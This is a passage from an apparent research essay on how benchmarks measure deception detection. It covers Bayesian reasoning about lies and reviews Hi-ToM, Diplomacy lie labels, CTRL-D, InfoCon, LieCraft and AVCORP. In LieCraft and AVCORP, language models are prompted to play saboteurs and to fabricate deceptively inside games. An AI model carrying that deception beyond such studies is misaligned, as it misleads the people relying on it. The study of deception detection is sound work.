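odds of a lie after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if she is lying ÷ chance of the evidence if she is honest)

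For Cleo, the odds are 1/9 × 0.30/0.03 = 10/9, a probability of 53%. Statisticians call the second factor, 0.30/0.03, the likelihood ratio, and here it is 10. In the original story, where Ana tells Cleo outright that she is free, the likelihood ratio is so large that the starting odds hardly matter. Even then Cleo can't be certain, because Ana might have lied to her and told Ben the truth.

With weaker evidence, the starting figure matters a lot. Someone who saw the ticket but thinks that Ana invents only one excuse in a hundred would arrive at 9%, which is lower than Ben's figure even though Ben has less evidence. A test therefore cannot mark 53% as the right answer unless it also gives the model a starting figure. It can safely include the question of whether the ticket should make Cleo more suspicious, because the answer is yes for any starting figure other than 0% or 100%, provided that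 liars are more likely than truth-tellers to have a ticket.

### A rule for whom to trust

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark of nested beliefs that failed the shortcut audit, includes characters who make false claims. It avoids degrees of suspicion by giving the models a rule that a character tends to trust a speaker who left the room later than the character did, because someone who stayed longer may have seen changes that the listener missed.

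In one story, five characters enter a workshop where a pear is in a red treasure chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and then Benjamin leave without touching it. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella then puts it back in the red chest and leaves. Outside, Aiden tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

| | Where they last saw the pear | Left before or after Aiden | Where they think it is after his claim |
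|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | blue suitcase | before | blue drawer |
| Charlotte | blue suitcase | before | blue drawer |
| Benjamin | blue suitcase | before | blue drawer |
| Aiden | blue crate | – | blue crate |
| Isabella | red chest | after | red chest |

Isabella watched Aiden put the pear in the crate, so she knows he does not believe it is in the drawer. This meets the conditions for recognising a lie, so she can do more than reject the claim. Aiden is also wrong about where the pear is, because he does not know that she moved it.

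The rule is less convincing for the other three. Leaving later gives Aiden better information, but it does not make him honest, and the same instructions tell the model that every character tends to lie. If Emma knew that, she would have reason to doubt the blue drawer and could no longer be confident about the blue suitcase either, yet the rule assigns her a firm false belief.

It also treats good evidence and no evidence alike. In the last line of the story, Emma privately tells Isabella that a radish is in a red suitcase. Emma left first, so Isabella does not accept this, just as she does not accept Aiden's claim. But she has conclusive grounds for rejecting Aiden's claim and only a general distrust of Emma's, since no radish appears anywhere else in the story.

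He and colleagues also assume that speakers always think their listeners believe them, so Aiden thinks that Isabella thinks the pear is in the drawer. The rules given to the models don't include this assumption. According to those rules, everybody knows the order in which people left, so a careful reader could conclude that Aiden expects Isabella not to believe him. On such a question, a model could be marked wrong for applying the rules it was given.

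In June 2023, GPT-4 answered 60.4% of questions correctly for stories without false claims and 55.8% for stories with them. Claude-instant's score fell from 49.3% to 42.0% and GPT-3.5's from 28.7% to 26.3%, while the score of Guanaco, an open model, stayed at 33.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score to 64.0% on the stories without false claims but made no difference on the others. He and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a false claim more chances to mislead the model. In one wrong answer, GPT-4 argued that a listener had no reason to doubt a claim because the speaker had made it in private, although the rule does not depend on privacy.

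These drops may have little to do with deception. Every claim in Hi-ToM is false, so the benchmark has no stories in which someone truthfully reports an object's location. The stories with claims also contain extra sentences and require an extra rule, and either could make them harder even if everyone were honest.

Later models, such as those Lu and colleagues trained, have scored higher on Hi-ToM, but they may not be better at judging whom to believe. Zhong and colleagues found a shortcut that relies on where an object was when a character left and ignores everything people say afterwards. It would wrongly give "the blue suitcase" as the answer for Emma, but it was right on nearly all the questions they audited, so false claims can have determined very few of those answers.

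### How people catch lies

Hi-ToM's characters decide whether to believe a speaker based on who left when. People often think they can tell from how a speaker looks and sounds. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they leaned towards believing what they heard.

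Such a judgement is weak evidence of a lie. These observers called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so the likelihood ratio is 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If an average observer watched Ana make her excuse and concluded that she was lying, the chance of a lie would rise from 10% to about 12%, whereas the ticket raised it to 53%.

Warning listeners that somebody may lie to them makes them more suspicious, so they catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

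Knowing something about the subject helps more. According to Social Science Space's *putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), the deception researcher Timothy Levine cites several experiments in which useful context raised accuracy to as much as 75%. He also cites a 2001 study in which college students watched interviews, and their accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus. If a listener correctly judges 75% of lies and 75% of truths, the likelihood ratio is 3. A verdict of "lying" would then raise the chance that Ana lied from 10% to 25%, which is still far from enough to recognise the lie.

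Outside the laboratory, people seem to discover most lies by means other than the liar's behaviour. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they found out. Most had relied on information from a third person, physical evidence, a conflict with something they already knew, or a confession. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, repeated and extended the study. They point out that people still believe behaviour gives liars away, although their own experience suggests otherwise.

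The students could report only the lies they had detected, so the study does not show how many they missed. It may also over-represent lies exposed by solid evidence, because someone who merely thought a friend looked shifty might never have confirmed the lie, and so might not have counted it as detected. Even so, the sources listed are ways to gain information access. Several of them usually become available only after the lie, as when Dev tells Ben the next day that Ana was free.

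Models that have only a speaker's words have the same shortage of evidence. Chain-of-thought prompting did not help on the texts that Velutharambath and colleagues collected, and it changed the models' bias from calling texts truthful to calling them deceptive.

*To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023) compared people and models on the same conversations, taken from 150 rounds of a 1950s television game show. Three contestants claim to be the same person, and four judges question them after hearing some true facts about that person. The real one has to answer truthfully, while the two impostors may lie. The judges picked the right contestant 41.3% of the time. GPT-4, given a transcript and two worked examples, was right 34.7% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. A version that first checked each answer against the known facts and looked for vagueness, overconfidence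 and half-truths did about as well as the judges. It couldn't see faces or hear voices, so these apparently gave the judges little advantage. Nobody knows how often an ideal judge would have been right, since a well-prepared impostor may give no wrong answers.

### Lies and suspicions in Diplomacy

To study suspicion properly, researchers need to know both what the speaker believed and what the listener suspected. Peskov and colleagues published a record of both in 2020, using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control countries in Europe, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players depend on each other's promises and often break them. Over twelve games, senders marked each message containing a lie, and receivers marked those they suspected.

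| | Receiver suspects a lie | Receiver does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marks a lie | the receiver has caught it | the lie has succeeded |
| Sender marks the truth | a false alarm | justified trust |

The sender's mark avoids the problem of Sartre's prisoner because it records what the speaker believed, not how things turned out. The receiver's mark is harder to interpret. A player who trusts a lie may have missed a warning sign or had none to notice. Because the negotiations are private, the player who could have contradicted the lie often hasn't heard it, as in Dev's case.

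Lies were also rare. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 842 among the 17,289 messages, or 4.9%. Of these, 286 were about moves, 28 feigned trust or loyalty, and 27 were false excuses like Ana's. With so few lies, even good evidence leads to many false alarms. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 10, as strong as the train ticket, would raise the chance of a lie from 4.9% to only 34%.

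Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to detect lies by asking whether an offer is too good to be true. They used CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level and can estimate how well each player is likely to do after any combination of moves. Suppose that Austria asks Italy for help and promises something in return. The method, called CTRL-D, calculates three differences:

- Bait: how much better off Italy would be if it helped instead of following its own plan, provided that Austria kept its promise.
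- Switch: how much Italy would lose, after helping, if Austria broke the promise.
- Edge: how much Austria would gain from Italy's help if Austria meant to break the promise all along.

As an invented example, suppose Austria keeps its word and Italy's position is worth 7 with the deal and 5 without it. The bait is then 2. If Italy helps and Austria betrays it, Italy's position is worth only 3, so the switch is 7 − 3 = 4. If Austria is treacherous, its own position is worth 8 with Italy's help and 6 without it, so the edge is 2. A classifier trained on messages from the same collection uses these three numbers and the message's text to predict whether the message is a lie.

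These numbers measure a player's motive to lie. An honest ally might make an offer with exactly the same values, just as Jamey might dislike expensive restaurants and also have to work. The numbers are still useful evidence, because a player who stands to gain a lot from a lie is more likely to tell one.

For comparison, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, the message, a summary of the board and the moves that CICERO expected the sender to make. When asked directly whether messages were deceptive, it labelled nearly half of them as lies. The test sample had 80 lies in 1,000 messages, so a model that flags half the messages can be right about at most 80 of those 500, or 16%. CTRL-D had a precision of 0.950, meaning that 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. However, precision does not account for the lies a detector misses. A detector that flagged only 20 messages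 and was right about 19 would also score 0.950, despite missing 61 of the 80 lies.

Llama was given the board and the expected moves, so a simple lack of information does not seem to explain its false alarms. But the comparison with CTRL-D is not entirely fair, because CTRL-D had learned from labelled examples what lies in these games look like and how rare they are. Neither result establishes how many of the 80 lies a careful receiver could have recognised at the time. That would require going through each lie and listing what its receiver knew.

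### Labels that need more than the model can see

A test can also withhold evidence on purpose. Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What People Choose Not to Say*, did this in InfoCon, a benchmark of 29,480 video clips from 15 films and 151 recorded rounds of social games such as Werewolf, in which some players hide their roles. Each clip lasts at most 12 seconds, and the model has to sort what the speaker is doing into one of six categories:

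| Category | What the speaker does | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | tells everything relevant | 40.2% |
| Selective withholding | tells the truth but leaves something out | 18.2% |
| Inadvertent leakage | lets something slip | 1.3% |
| Fabrication | says something that contradicts the facts | 10.1% |
| Evasion | avoids the question | 18.1% |
| Defensive counterclaim | denies or reverses an accusation | 12.2% |

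Only fabrication and some counterclaims are lies in the sense used here, but all the categories depend on what the speaker knows and wants to hide.

To label each clip, a group of AI agents received the whole film or game, together with a screenplay, a literary source or the players' true roles. They worked out the facts, what the speaker knew and what the listener could expect to hear, and another agent then chose the category. In a clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that he might like to buy. The label is selective withholding because, in the full story, she is deliberately not telling him what it is or why it matters. A viewer who sees only the 11-second clip may think she is just starting an ordinary sale.

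Bian and colleagues score the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the six categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best model without training on InfoCon scored 0.239. Picking a category at random would score about 0.15, given how often each one occurs in the test. After training on InfoCon clips, Qwen3-Omni improved from 0.236 to 0.393.

The improvement suggests that the clips contain more usable information than the untrained models used. But part of it may come from a shortcut, which is to recognise whether a clip comes from a film or a game. In the collection, 77% of film clips fall into the three categories that count as consistent with truthful communication, compared with 31% of game clips. A rule that calls every film clip consistent and every game clip inconsistent would therefore be right for 74% of the whole collection. The best model, the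 trained Qwen3-Omni, got 73% right on the same two-way distinction in the test clips. The comparison is rough because the test clips have a slightly different mixture of categories, but the rule might match the model's score.

The shortcut explains only part of the six-way score. Answering "full disclosure" for every film and "evasion" for every game would give a macro-F1 of about 0.21 on the whole collection, so the trained model must have learned something else, particularly about counterclaims. It failed most clearly where the answer depends on hidden knowledge. It found none of the 187 cases of leakage, and its success at finding selective withholding fell from 47% to 16%.

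InfoCon cannot show whether the models reason badly or lack the information they need. Two graduate students labelled 100 of the clips and agreed with each other 83% of the time, but they had the full evidence. Nobody measured how well people do with only the clip. If people also scored around 0.4, the trained model would already be doing about as well as a person can with the clips, whereas a human score of 0.8 would point to a weakness in the models. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that a clip may not contain enough to settle its label, but they still call reasoning about interaction "a key bottleneck", which their experiment does not establish.

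### Finding the saboteur in a card game

Hidden-role games provide partial evidence that builds up over time. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five language models play a card game in which each secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators try to complete a mission and expose the defectors, who try to sabotage it without being found out. Defectors know everybody's role, while cooperators know only their own.

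The players pass a hand of cards around the table, and each secretly plays one card. They shuffle the played cards and turn them over. Everyone sees how many harmful cards came up, but not who played them. Each player also remembers the hand they received and the hand they passed on, so neighbours have different evidence about each other.

A harmful card does not prove bad intentions, because a cooperator may have had nothing better to play. Olson and colleagues calculate that even five cooperators who play as well as possible have about a 9% chance of producing three harmful cards in a mission. Suppose that half of all missions have a single defector, who always manages to get three such cards played. After seeing them, a cooperator should put the chance of a defector at

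0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 92%

That is strong evidence that somebody is lying about their role, but it does not identify the person. Without other evidence, each of the four other players has only a 23% chance of being the defector. The tests based on Ana's excuse never separate the question of whether someone is lying from the question of who it is, because they specify whose statement is in doubt.

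At the end of a mission, each player may accuse someone or decline. The score depends on how hard the defectors were to find. With n = 4 other players, of whom d are defectors, a correct accusation earns n/d points, a false one loses 1 + d/n, and declining earns 1 − 2d/n. With one defector, these come to 4, −1.25 and 0.5 points. Random accusations would then average 0.06 points, so a player with no evidence does better to decline.

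The twelve models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. If every mission had exactly one defector and the models always accused someone, these averages would mean the models were right 45% to 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Missions varied, so these percentages only indicate the rough scale. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

LieCraft has no result for an ideal player who makes the best use of the cards and the discussion, so it does not separate poor reasoning from missing information. A model that accuses the wrong player may have reasoned poorly, or it may have accused the most likely suspect and been unlucky. Most of the deception that the models detect is also not lying in the strict sense. When Olson and colleagues classified the defectors' successful deceptive remarks, outright falsehoods made up at most 9% for any model. Most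 were attempts to influence the other players or shift blame.

### Grading suspicion in Avalon

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, come closest to measuring degrees of suspicion. They built 250 artificial games of Avalon, in which three Good players try to identify two Evil ones. In each round, two or three players go on a quest and secretly play a "pass" or "fail" card, and a single "fail" makes the quest fail. Good players always play "pass". The model under test plays a Good player called the Investigator, who reads the discussion after each quest and rates every other player's suspiciousness on a five-step scale from minimal to extreme.

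The quest results alone can justify different degrees of suspicion. The Investigator knows that two of the other four players are Evil, which leaves six possible pairs. If a quest fails, the Investigator can rule out the pairs that could not have caused the failure. In the table below, W, X, Y and Z are the other players, and the remaining pairs are treated as equally likely.

| What the Investigator has seen | W is Evil | X is Evil | Y is Evil | Z is Evil |
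|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A quest with W, X and the Investigator fails | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| A quest with only W and the Investigator fails | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the last row, W must have played the "fail" card, because the Investigator did not. Saad and colleagues require the model to rate such a player as extremely suspicious. The other cases leave room for judgement, so the players' statements matter.

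One reward they used to train their own detectors checks whether the Evil players received higher suspicion ratings than the Good ones. Like the question about Cleo and the ticket, it needs only a ranking, not exact probabilities. But it compares the ratings with the players' true roles, not with the evidence. A Good player who has been on two failed quests may deserve more suspicion than an Evil player who has been on none, and the reward would penalize a model for ranking the Good player higher, even if its reasoning was sound. Such cases should average out over many games.

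Saad and colleagues tested the models on 25 games kept out of training. A game counts as solved if the Investigator names exactly the two Evil players at the end.

| Detector | Games solved (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with the same prompt as the best version | 12 |
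| Random guessing | about 4 |

The other studies lack reference answers like these, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the same kind of evidence that the detectors receive, without access to the true roles. If GPT-5.4 could solve 23 games, then the evidence allows more than the 18 that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, and at least five of Claude's seven failures probably come from its reasoning.

The reference score may be somewhat too high. GPT-5.4 wrote two candidate answers for each round, and a judging model that knew the true roles chose between them. In 79% of pairs, both answers met all the quality criteria, and the judge chose the one closer to the truth. This advantage seems to have been small, because two people who did not know the roles reviewed 79 of these ties, and one made the same choice as the judge in 77 of them and the other in 78.

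A more serious doubt is that a detector may be learning the wording language models give to bad liars, rather than who knew what. The quest results identify the Evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games, and in nearly all the others, identifying the pair depends on what the players say. Language models wrote those statements after being told each speaker's role, a tactic such as "strategic fabrication", and a level of skill. The instructions made the least skilled deceivers prone to obvious giveaways such as contradicting themselves.

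Saad and colleagues also tested their detectors on 20 games played by people. The version that solved 72% of the artificial games solved 35% of the human games, up from 20% before training. The human games have a sixth player and special roles that the artificial ones leave out, so the absence of scripted giveaways may not explain the whole drop from 72%.
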